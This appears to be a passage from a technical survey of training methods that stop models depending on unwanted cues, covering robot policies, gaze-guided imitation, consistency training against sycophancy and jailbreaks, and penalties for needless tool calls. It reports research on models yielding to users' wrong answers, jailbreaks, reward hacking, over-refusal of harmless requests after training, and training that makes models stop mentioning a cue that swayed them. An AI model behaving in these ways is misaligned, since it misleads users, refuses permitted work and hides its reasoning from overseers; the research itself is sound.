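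0.7 × action loss with ℓ + 0.3 × action loss without ℓ − 0.1 × R

where R stands for the log ratio above. After training, the robot runs only the version that sees the instruction.

However, LangForce's calculation of R departs from the derivation. It takes the probability that the network assigns to the instruction given the image and the image-only queries, and subtracts the probability given the image alone. Since the network computes those queries from the image, they cannot add any information about the instruction. Training also treats the subtracted term as a constant, so what remains is close to an ordinary loss for predicting the instruction. That loss may instead help by preserving the network's language ability. In Lian and colleagues' examples, LangForce could still solve a mathematics problem after robot training, while the baseline produced gibberish.

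Adding the query tokens and the new loss raised success in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. The query tokens alone raised it to 57.5%, so the loss accounts for most of the gain. On RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. A real robot arm placed the requested vegetable correctly in 97 of 120 trials, up from 71. With a block of a colour absent from training, it succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, up from 2.

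*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from a rival group, evaluated LangForce on a harder test, LIBERO-PRO, which is a set of conflict tests built from LIBERO. These tests either ask for a different object in the same scene or swap the positions of objects while keeping the same instruction. The paper compared LangForce with π0.5, a widely used robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence.

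| Suite | New request: π0.5 | New request: LangForce | Objects moved: π0.5 | Objects moved: LangForce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1% | 48% | 20% | 11% |
| Object | 1% | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Goal | 0% | 11% | 38% | 4% |

LangForce did better than π0.5 when the request changed and worse when the objects moved. The *APT* paper suggests that tying actions so closely to language suppressed the visual information needed to adapt to a new layout. But π0.5 is not the model LangForce started from, so other differences could also explain the pattern. The baseline for new requests is also uncertain, because *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 29.6% for π0.5 on new requests in the same three suites, far above the 0 to 1% in the table. The drop when objects move is harder to dismiss, because the paper's figures for π0.5 on those tests are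 close to the table's or higher.

### Losses on regions that people marked

People can also point to the part of an image that should or should not matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this through the input gradient, which measures how much a network's output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. They marked pixels that should be irrelevant and penalized the gradient there:

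loss = classification error + λ Σ (m_d × g_d)²

The mark m_d is 1 if pixel d is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and g_d is the gradient of the summed log-probabilities with respect to pixel d. Whoever marks an image needs to know where the proxy is, but not what the network has learned.

Their test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate in training and 55% in testing. With the penalty on the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained on digits without squares. On a simpler task with two equally good rules, marking only 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to switch the network to the other rule, provided every training batch included some of them.

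Ordinary validation data contain the same proxy, so they cannot be used to choose λ. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms of the loss are about the same size. When they raised it much further, the network did no better than guessing. A small gradient is also weak evidence that the network does not depend on a region, because when a network is very confident, its gradients can be close to zero even for the pixels it depends on.

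Marking regions by hand is slow, and human gaze offers a cheaper substitute. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded the eye movements of people playing 15 Atari games and driving in a simulator. They turned the gaze points into a mask that is bright where the player looked, including shortly before and after the current frame. The training loss is

imitation loss + λ × mean squared difference(activation map, gaze mask)

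The activation map shows how strongly the last convolutional layer, the final stage of the network's image processing, responds at each place in the image. The extra term raises this activity where the person looked and lowers it elsewhere. The robot or game-playing agent needs no gaze data after training.

The planted proxy was a display of the player's previous action, added to the game image. Players often repeat an action, so an agent can imitate them fairly well by copying the display. Averaged over the games, the gaze loss improved on ordinary imitation by 13.0% in the normal games and by 27.1% in those with the display. GRIL, an earlier method that predicts the gaze point through a separate output, improved on ordinary imitation by 5.2% and 12.8%, respectively. In the driving simulator, the gaze loss improved on ordinary imitation by 8.5% on unseen routes, though this result comes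 from a single trained model per method.

Much of that improvement is unrelated to the proxy. A more direct measure, calculated from the published scores, is each agent's score with the display as a share of its own score without it. On average, this share was about 70% for ordinary imitation and about 78% for the gaze-trained agents. In the game DemonAttack, the gaze loss raised the score both with and without the display, but the display still lowered the agent's score by 61%, compared with 64% for ordinary imitation.

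Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a policy would be unaffected by proxies if gaze never depended on them and the network's features contained exactly the information in the gaze mask. They note that neither condition holds in practice, because people get distracted and an agent needs to know what an object is as well as where it is. They also say their method does not address proxies spread over time, such as when an agent infers its previous action from a sequence of frames and habitually repeats it.

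All losses of this kind pick out cues by location, so they cannot separate cues in the same place. A gaze mask on the yellow gem from the maze experiments would cover both its colour and its shape. In the original CoinRun levels, a mask on the coin would be right next to the wall.

### When the input matters in the wrong way

Suppose a robot has memorized one location for each object name. When the instruction changes from "soup" to "butter", the arm moves to a different location, so a loss that compares outputs with and without the instruction would count this as success. If someone then moves the soup, the robot still reaches for its old location.

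Zhang and colleagues found policies that behave this way. They tested six vision-language-action models on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When the requested object was swapped with another, five of the models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old location. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

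Since the instruction had not changed, these failures could have come from the familiar scene or from the familiar name. To distinguish the two, the researchers kept a scene fixed and requested a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the location from the scene's original task, so the instruction barely affected them. In contrast, π0, π0-FAST and in most cases π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been in training. Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern a scene shortcut and the second an instruction shortcut. A loss that rewards dependence on the instruction targets the scene shortcut but could strengthen the instruction shortcut.

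Attention to the right object did not guarantee the right action either. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, π0.5's attention from the words "wine bottle" to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%, while attention in the other two models of the same family did not follow the bottle. Yet π0.5 still reached mostly for old locations, so a loss that only requires attention to fall in the marked region may not produce the right action.

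To see whether π0.5 used what this attention found, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes through the network separately. In the first, image patches read the instruction and the action part then reads the patches, which allows the network to locate the named object. In the second, the action part reads the instruction directly. They counted reaches to moved objects more strictly than before, excluding those that a memorized location could explain:

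| Blocked route | Moved object reached, of 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

So the same instruction pulled the arm towards the object by one route and towards the object's old location by the other. When the objects were in their original places, 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded with the direct route blocked. Both routes then led to the same place, so the conflict could not show up in those scenes.

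Their remedy strengthens one route and suppresses the other while the robot is running, without any further training. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random noise and repeatedly correcting it. At each step, the method replaces the correction u with

u + 5g − d

where g is the part of u that disappears when the main camera's image patches cannot read the object names, and d is the part that disappears when the action part cannot read the instruction directly. On LIBERO-PRO's Object suite with moved objects, the arm reached the right object in 52.6% of attempts, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

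For comparison, they tested CAG, an existing method that amplifies the difference between running π0.5 with the whole instruction and without it. The losses above reward the same contrast, but CAG applies it after training. Averaged over three suites with moved objects, CAG reduced correct reaches from 62.6% to 61.1%, and it lowered success on the original tasks to 87.7%. For the alphabet soup, correct reaches fell from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the other attempts ended at the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. On a different benchmark that gives new instructions in familiar scenes, CAG raised correct reaches from 17.7% to 24.7%, compared with 30.9% for the two-route method.

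Separating the routes helps only if the network can find the object. For the barbecue sauce, π0.5's attention was only slightly stronger on the right bottle, and neither strengthening one route nor suppressing the other improved its reaching. Distance also limited the method. When targets had moved more than 30 centimetres, it reached half of them, up from 24%, but completed only 13% of the tasks. Replacing g with a push in the true direction of the target raised the share of targets reached to 81%, so at long distances the network's own signal was often too weak or inaccurate to redirect the arm.

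## Consistency training: making answers ignore an unwanted cue

Consistency training makes a model's output the same whether or not an unwanted cue is present, as Gao and colleagues' noise penalty did. LangForce and similar methods instead make the output depend more on an input the model should use. Most research on consistency training concerns sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user even when the user is wrong.

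Suppose a test asks for the product of −8 and −4 and offers (A) −4, (B) 4, (C) 32 and (D) −32. A model that answers C may switch to B when the prompt also includes the hint "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training pairs the plain prompt with the hinted one and trains the model to treat the second like the first:

loss = d( f(hinted prompt), f(plain prompt) )

Here f is the model's output or some part of its internal state, and d measures how far apart the two values of f are. The target is the model's own response to the plain prompt, so nobody has to supply the correct answer.

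### Four things to match

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). BCT fine-tunes a model to produce the same output tokens for the hinted prompt as the original model produced for the plain prompt. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on one type of biasing cue reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks, and by 37% on average for other types of cue.

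Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the residual stream, the running list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token and that every layer reads and updates. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, first checked whether this could work at all. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small model, on hinted prompts while overwriting its activations with those from the plain prompts. The model resisted the hint 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting only one layer gave 65%. ACT trains the model to produce such activations by itself:

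ACT loss = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(hinted) − h₀(plain)‖²

where h is an activation of the model in training and h₀ the matching activation of the original model. Training was unstable when the loss covered every token, so it covers only the stretch of text that ends both prompts, after the hint.

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the tokens so far, and draws most from those with the largest weights. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduced attention consistency training (AttCT), which penalizes any difference between these weights with and without the hint. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric, bounded variant of the KL divergence.

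Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) matches only how often the model gives the hinted answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many answers to both prompts and reward each answer to the hinted prompt by

reward = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

where p is the rate of the hinted answer with the hint, p_ref is the rate without it, and T is 1 if this answer is the hinted one and 0 otherwise. If the rates are 40% and 5%, a hinted answer earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21 and any other answer earns +0.14. GRPO then makes the hinted answer rarer until the rates agree and the reward is zero.

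Imran and colleagues wanted to avoid a side effect of BCT. Its training targets come from prompts without the cue, so they never mention it, and the model also learns not to mention cues. In both models they tested, BCT made responses less likely to mention the cue even when the cue had switched the answer to a wrong option, which makes its influence harder to notice in the model's reasoning. RMCT mostly avoided this, although one model mentioned the training cue less. RMCT also worked with 64 training questions, though it sampled 256 answers for each, whereas BCT needed at least 2,000 examples.

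The original papers report sizeable gains. Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT each raised four Gemma models' resistance to wrong hints by about 10 to 15 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash already resisted 86.0% of them, and this rose to 89.2% with BCT and 86.7% with ACT. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by at most 2.5 points. Gautam and colleagues report that AttCT cut the effect of hints on new questions to an average of 1.9% of its original size across five models.

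Irpan and colleagues also used the methods against jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusal. On one test, BCT reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT reduced it to 52.2%. But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that resembled attacks. In one set of these requests, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

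### One comparison of all four

Each of these papers used its own data and tests. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used all four methods to train the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions. Of the 27 outcomes they scored, 14 matched predictions they had written down before the experiments.

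The training set had 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. The suggestion was right for 239 of them. The models answered with a letter, without reasoning first. The test set had 1,703 prompts built from 465 other questions. It included the trained type of cue and five new types, such as an argument for a wrong option or a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation.

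Harmful-cue following is how often a cue for a wrong option makes a model choose that option, among questions it answers correctly without a cue. In the example, the model switches from 32 to 4. Helpful-cue following is how often a cue for the correct option makes the model choose that option, among questions it gets wrong without a cue. Gupta and colleagues call a fix selective if it lowers harmful-cue following by at least 5 percentage points and helpful-cue following by at most half as much.

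This table gives harmful-cue following on the test set, averaged over three training runs per method:

| Method | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, new cue types | Llama, trained cue | Llama, new cue types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

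Every method works on the trained cue and lowers accuracy on questions without cues by at most 5 points. Transfer to new types of cue is weaker. Gautam and colleagues report far better transfer, but to new questions with familiar hint wordings, so the two results are compatible. BCT left Llama's average unchanged, but the model followed planted earlier answers less often (58.0%, down from 75.1%) and arguments for a wrong option more often (74.3%, up from 50.9%).

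Part of RMCT's apparent lead over BCT on Gemma comes from a preference for answer D. After training, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that favours D will seem to resist hints for A, B and C. When Gupta and colleagues adjusted for this preference, RMCT's advantage on new cue types nearly disappeared on Gemma but remained on Llama.

BCT's result on Gemma also needs correcting for the effect of fine-tuning without hints. A control model, fine-tuned on the same answers and general instruction data but with no hints in the prompts, achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction in following the trained cue. On Llama, the same control made the model follow hints slightly more than before.

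The rankings might differ in other settings, since BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before answering. Gupta and colleagues also repeated RMCT in its original setting, where it lowered the rate of switching to the wrong option on the trained cue from 65% to about 36%, compared with about 14% in the logs Imran and colleagues released.

### Correct hints lose their influence too

The earlier evaluations used only hints that named a wrong answer, so they could not show what happens to good ones. The training data for sycophancy in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), a later variant, likewise suggest only wrong answers. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly without a hint, both before and after training. They then added a hint for either the correct option or another wrong one. The table gives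 how often the model chose the hinted option before and after training:

| Method | Gemma, correct hint | Gemma, wrong hint | Llama, correct hint | Llama, wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

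Helpful and harmful hints lose nearly the same amount of influence. In a separate test with hints at several places in the prompt, the following of helpful hints fell 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the following of harmful ones. The exception was BCT on Llama, where the ratio was 3.55 because the following of harmful hints barely fell.

This follows from the objective. BCT's target is an answer that the original model sampled from the plain question, so the hint adds no information about the target beyond what the question provides. A model therefore minimizes the loss by giving the same probabilities with and without the hint. ACT's and AttCT's losses reach zero when the activations or attention weights are the same in both cases, and RMCT makes no further correction when the rates agree. None of these conditions depends on which answer is right. When a correct hint would have prevented a mistake,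 the training target is often that mistake. Of the 239 training questions with correct hints, BCT's target disagreed with the hint on 144 for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

How much this matters depends on how often the hints are right. In these experiments the letter came from a dataset, not a person who might know the answer. The training hints were right only 20% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among four options, so ignoring them was sensible. But a real user may know something the model does not, and a model trained this way would also give that user's correct suggestion little weight. Methods that act directly on attention can have the same flaw. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a companion paper by Gupta, Zhang and Jin, describes one that suppresses a user's stated answer whether or not it is correct.

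An obvious remedy is to let the target depend on the hint, and Gupta and colleagues tried two versions. Bayes-BCT treats the hint as evidence from someone who is right with probability r. It multiplies the original model's probability for the hinted option by r and every other option's by (1 − r)/(K − 1), where K is the number of options, then samples the target in proportion to these weights. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, 32, a probability of 90% and a wrong answer, 4, a probability of 10%, and the hint favours 4. With r = 0.8 and four options, the weights are 0.06 for 32 and 0.08 for 4, so the target is wrong 57% of the time. Those wrong targets train the model to follow a wrong hint on a question it knows.

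Gold-gated BCT uses the answer key. It keeps the model's own answer when that is right, replaces a wrong answer when the hint is right, and drops the remaining questions. Every target is then correct. On Gemma, the two versions compare with ordinary BCT as follows:

| Training targets | Fall in harmful-cue following | Fall in helpful-cue following |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BCT | 30 points | 38 points |
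| Bayes-BCT, r = 0.8 | 19 points | 28 points |
| Gold-gated BCT | 23 points | 24 points |

Both versions preserved more of the benefit of correct hints, but only by weakening the fix overall. On Llama, neither clearly reduced harmful-cue following. The gold-gated result may arise because dropping questions makes the remaining hints more reliable. From the counts in the paper, about a third of them are correct, up from a fifth. A model can fit such data better by relying on all hints slightly more, which is easier than distinguishing correct hints from wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues point instead to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers on data where half of the hints are right.

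### Hints in a new place

In training, every hint came before the question. Gupta and colleagues then put hints at four places in the prompt and measured what share of harmful-cue following each method removed. A negative number means the trained model followed wrong hints more often than the original model did.

| Model and method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
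|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

Only RMCT on Llama keeps most of its effect at the end of the prompt. Gemma's RMCT figures are again due in large part to its tendency to answer D. Under a stricter count that corrects for this, RMCT on Gemma removes 18% just after the options and 10% at the end of the prompt.

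Late hints are also stronger before training. The original Gemma followed 88% of wrong hints at the end of the prompt, compared with 49% at the start. To separate strength from position, the researchers compared early and late hints that the original model followed about equally often. ACT on Llama still removed 82% of the early hints' effect but only 17% of the late hints' effect. New wordings made little difference as long as the hint stayed before the options.

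For ACT and AttCT, part of the reason may be that these models process text from left to right. A hint at the start can influence how the model processes every word of the question, which are the words the two losses act on. A hint at the end leaves the question's activations unchanged, so the training has little to correct.

BCT's original recipe varies the position of the hint, but the training data used here did not, which made the problem worse. When Gupta and colleagues restored that variation, BCT removed 93% of harmful-cue following on Gemma and 55% on Llama for hints at the end of the prompt. On Llama, however, the reduction for hints at the start fell from 72% to 38%. Correct hints still lost more influence than wrong ones on both models.

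### The heads that carry the hint

Training could stop a model from following hints either by removing the mechanism behind the behaviour or by only weakening its effect. *Many Biases, One Circuit* traced cue following to a few attention heads that already exist after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The "reader" heads attend to the hinted letter, and the "writer" heads carry much of its effect to the answer.

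To examine the mistakes that hints still caused after consistency training, Gupta and colleagues ran the model on the hinted prompt but replaced these heads' activations with those from the plain prompt. Before training, this corrected 82% of hint-induced mistakes on Gemma and 65% on Llama. After training, it corrected 84 to 91% on Gemma and 60 to 81% on Llama, depending on the method. Replacing random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The remaining mistakes therefore still depend on the same heads.

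The researchers also tried to locate the fix by copying attention weights from the trained model into the original one. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of two blocks of layers before the circuit reproduced 49 to 73% of the fixes, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. On Gemma, the reader heads' attention to the hint fell by about a fifth on questions that these methods had fixed, but barely changed on questions where the hint still influenced the answer. This suggests that training partly reduces the signal that reaches the heads, though the attention evidence is only a correlation. RMCT changes other weights as well, so copying attention weights cannot locate its fix.

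Earlier work had suggested that BCT learns a different solution from the methods that match internal states. Irpan and colleagues found that BCT pushed the activations for hinted and plain prompts further apart, while ACT brought them together. Gautam and colleagues compared the average change each method made to a Gemma model's activations and found that ACT and AttCT changed them in similar directions, while BCT changed them in a different one. Neither test examined the circuit, so the model may still use the same heads after each method despite these differences.

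### Relapse after further training

If the mechanism survives, later training might bring the behaviour back. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 125 steps on 2,000 harmless instruction-following examples. They gave the original models, which had received no consistency training, the same treatment as a control. These are the rates of harmful-cue following on the trained cue:

| Model | Original | BCT | ACT | AttCT | RMCT |
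|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before | 49.0% | 11.6% | 24.1% | 25.7% | 9.1% |
| Gemma, after | 58.9% | 18.5% | 33.0% | 36.3% | 19.9% |
| Llama, before | 55.5% | 35.0% | 23.6% | 27.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama, after | 69.9% | 49.2% | 43.4% | 42.7% | 19.2% |

The methods lost 19 to 45% of their original improvement on Gemma and 29 to 67% on Llama. But the original models also became more sycophantic, by 10 and 14 points respectively. Once the researchers subtracted that rise, no method's loss on Gemma was distinguishable from zero. The largest remaining loss on Llama was 16%, for ACT, and its margin of error included zero.

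So most of the apparent relapse is a general effect of the fine-tuning, and every trained model still followed wrong hints less often than its original had at the start. However, the rate at which RMCT-trained Llama followed wrong hints more than quadrupled from a very low start, a much larger rise in log-odds than the original model's. On the new cue types, Gemma also lost all of its modest improvement from ACT and AttCT, and the general effect explains only part of that loss.

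### When the model is already sycophantic

Consistency training copies the model's behaviour on the plain prompt, so it helps only if that behaviour is good. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that it could make a model consistently unsafe. In their jailbreak experiments, they kept only the harmful requests that the model refused without the wrapping.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens without such a safeguard. They first fine-tuned open models to misbehave in a specific way, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. To produce sycophancy, they trained models to confirm users' correct answers to problems about greatest common divisors, and then tested whether the models also confirmed wrong ones. "Emergent misalignment" in the table means broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of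 harmful examples, such as risky financial advice. The figures are average changes in the rate of misbehaviour, over 20 runs each:

| Misbehaviour trained in first | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Reliance on a spurious correlation | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

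ACT increased sycophancy in 90% of runs. BCT also increased it, but not by a statistically significant amount. Neither method had a statistically significant effect on spurious correlations. The spurious-correlation case is the closest to the CoinRun problem, because those models had learned to rate restaurant reviews partly by whether they mentioned a feature such as the ambiance.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference from earlier results to their starting models, whose answers were often sycophantic even on plain prompts. But the plain prompt in their printed example only asks for a greatest common divisor and gives no user's answer to agree with. The sycophancy may lie in the fixed pattern of validation and praise that they saw in sycophantic outputs, which a model could produce even when the user has proposed no answer.

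The danger seems smaller for instruction-tuned models. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base versions but barely changed it (−0.2 points) in the instruction-tuned ones. Africa and Mani, who ran the comparison, recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing again afterwards.

Stable behaviour can also be good in one setting and harmful in another. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep a Gemma model calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers. The model became calmer, but jailbreaks against it succeeded 87% of the time, up from 49%. They suggest that it had learned to keep engaging under pressure, even when it should have refused.

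## Mixed rewards: paying for how the task is done

A mixed reward can target behavior the model does not yet show, while consistency training can only spread what the model already does on a plain prompt to other prompts.

### What a correct answer leaves open

Suppose an agent may search the web before it answers a question, and let s be the probability that it searches. If only correct answers earn reward, then

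expected reward = s × P(correct | search) + (1 − s) × P(correct | no search)

A small rise in s changes the expected reward in proportion to P(correct | search) − P(correct | no search). This difference is zero on a mathematics problem where the agent ignores the search results. The reward then neither encourages nor discourages searching, so a habit learned on other questions can persist.

Chance makes this worse because GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, including those in a needless search. If three of the four correct answers in a group happen to contain a search, and only one of the four wrong answers does, the update makes searching more likely on that question. These chance effects cancel out on average, but Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* that they dilute the signal from questions where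 a tool helps and lead to more ineffective tool calls.

### Needless web searches

Yang and colleagues planted a cue to see whether such a habit would form. They trained the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running Python code. In each run they added one cue only to the factual questions, and to all of them. The cues were a source label reading "WEB_INDEX_742", the tag "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of them carried any information about whether a search was needed.

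The penalty of 0.5 applied to each tool call that GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judged unnecessary. The judge was given the question, the type of tool and the agent's input. Its instructions defined a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool. Necessary calls earned no bonus, so the agent could not raise its reward by calling tools more often.

The researchers then added the cue to mathematics problems. "Extra searches" below is the percentage-point rise in the share of problems on which the agent searched. Accuracy refers to problems with the cue.

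| Cue | Test set | Extra searches, answer reward only | Extra searches, with penalty | Accuracy, answer reward only | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | DeepMath | +21.7 | 0.0 | 48.8% | 55.2% |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | +9.5 | +0.3 | 81.6% | 91.8% |
| Source label | DeepMath | +19.9 | 0.0 | 53.4% | 55.2% |
| Source label | GSM8K | +39.2 | 0.0 | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| "REFERENCE" | DeepMath | +7.7 | +0.2 | 56.4% | 58.6% |
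| "REFERENCE" | GSM8K | +20.1 | +0.1 | 86.4% | 92.0% |

Agents trained without any cue searched at most 1.8 points more often when one appeared, so the habit came from training with a cue. The penalty removed the habit without reducing accuracy. In five of the six rows, the penalized agent was more accurate than an agent trained without a cue. The exception was the source label on DeepMath, where the penalized agent scored 55.2% and the agent trained without a cue scored 59.0%.

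The answer reward alone gave the agent little incentive to drop the habit. With the source label, the agent searched on 40.1% of GSM8K problems instead of 0.9%, but its accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%.

However, the published results for penalized agents cover only mathematics, where the right number of searches is close to zero. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would produce the same zeros. This could have happened because the judge's standard is a "competent model", which may know facts that a 7-billion-parameter agent has to look up. A test on factual questions would show whether the penalty taught the agent when to search or just to search less.

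The effect depended heavily on how often the cue accompanied search questions in training. For the answer tags, Yang and colleagues varied the share of cue-bearing training examples that were factual questions. Extra searches on DeepMath were 21.7 points at 100%, 12.1 at 90%, 11.7 at 80% and 0.0 at 70%, and stayed within about 2 points of zero at 60% and 50%. GSM8K showed the same drop between 80% and 70%. The effect of Jia and Wu's answer tags also rose steeply, at a somewhat higher reliability. Each level here is a single run with a single cue, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

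### Skill and the hold of a cue

The result was different in the reverse experiment, where Yang and colleagues put cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, on the mathematics problems and then tested the cues on factual questions. The cues raised needless Python calls by at most 5.2 points, no more than in agents trained without a cue.

Their explanation is that the agent associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. Over the 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The agent had therefore learned to benefit from searching but not from running code.

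The programming cues might also have been weaker, so the researchers swapped the cues between the two tasks. Search-related cues on the mathematics problems still produced no clear rise in Python calls. On the factual questions, which the agent did learn, programming cues raised searches by at most 3.5 points. A strong habit thus appeared only when the agent was learning the task and the cue's meaning suited the tool. In Jia and Wu's experiments, the nonsense tag "Florp" worked as well as a meaningful one, but that tag pointed directly to the correct answer.

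If skill is the deciding factor, agents will need more protection as they improve. The evidence for skill's role is thin because it comes from one task that the agent learned and one that it did not, and the two differ in many other ways. Training longer, until the agent also improved at mathematics, would test this more directly. All of these results come from one model, with one random seed per run, and 30 steps cover the 1,000 questions only about twice.

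### Bonuses for using a tool

Many developers have the opposite worry, that an agent will not use its tools enough. Cui and colleagues summarize the usual remedies in one formula:

reward = correct answer + λ_f × format + λ_t × w(question) × tool bonus − λ_n × number of calls

The weight w(question) can make the bonus larger on questions where a tool is more useful. Leaving out this weight causes problems. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents rewarded for any tool call made very many calls, many of them redundant, while agents rewarded for tool calls only when the answer was also right made few.

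*ToolVision* (2026) sets the weight by having the agent attempt each question with and without tools before reinforcement learning begins. A question qualifies for a larger bonus only if the agent answers it correctly with tools and rarely does so without them. This measures the agent's own need for tools, which may differ from a stronger model's, and so avoids the problem with a judge that assumes a competent model. *TACO* (2026) also does without a judge. It has the agent answer before and after a tool call and scores the call by the change, so a misleading call gets a negative score.

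Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, reward an agent for the purpose of each tool call and for what it takes from the result. For every training question, a stronger model uses the agent's earlier attempts to list the pieces of evidence needed. A judge checks whether the agent's stated intention before the call matches an item on the list, and whether its reasoning after the call contains the required information. Calls that match no item, or that seek the same item again, reduce the reward. The resulting agent averaged 60.6% on four search benchmarks, against 58.1% for the best rival, and 83.4% against 81.9% on three visual benchmarks.

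Cui and colleagues object to this approach. They found that directly rewarding a tool's estimated usefulness can push a model to call the tool almost always or almost never, without improving its choice of when to do so. They instead keep the reward for correct answers and change which questions the agent practises on. At a given point in the agent's reasoning, they sample four continuations with a tool's output and four without. If the tool raises the success rate by at least 0.5, they class the question as repairable. Repairable questions make up at least 40% of training, and questions where the tool does harm make up at least 20%.

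In the formula at the start of this section, the difference between searching and not searching is far from zero for both kinds of question, so the answer reward can itself teach the agent when to use the tool. Cui and colleagues report leading results on 12 standard benchmarks, but these contain no planted cues, so the results do not show whether the method would have prevented the habit that Yang and colleagues produced.

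### Scoring what the model says it sees

Vision-language models can also answer correctly while misdescribing the image. *Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. Human annotators then read the model's reasoning on 50 test problems. Training had raised the number of correct answers from 30 to 38, but the number of correct image descriptions only from 22 to 24. Of the 38 correct answers, 15 came with a wrong description of something essential, such as a triangle that wasn't in the figure.

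Their remedy scores the description against notes. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved the training problems, and a language model extracted short statements about each image from the correct solutions, such as "GE = 10". This produced notes for 1,442 problems. During training, a judge that sees only text checks which of the statements the model's response reflects, and the perception reward is the share that it finds:

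perception reward = statements reflected in the response / statements in the notes

With this term alone, the model began to repeat itself, which hurt its reasoning, so Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for repeated phrases. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks, calculated where necessary from the published scores.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with answer reward | 50.6% |
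| Repetition penalty added | 51.7% |
| Perception reward added | 51.6% |
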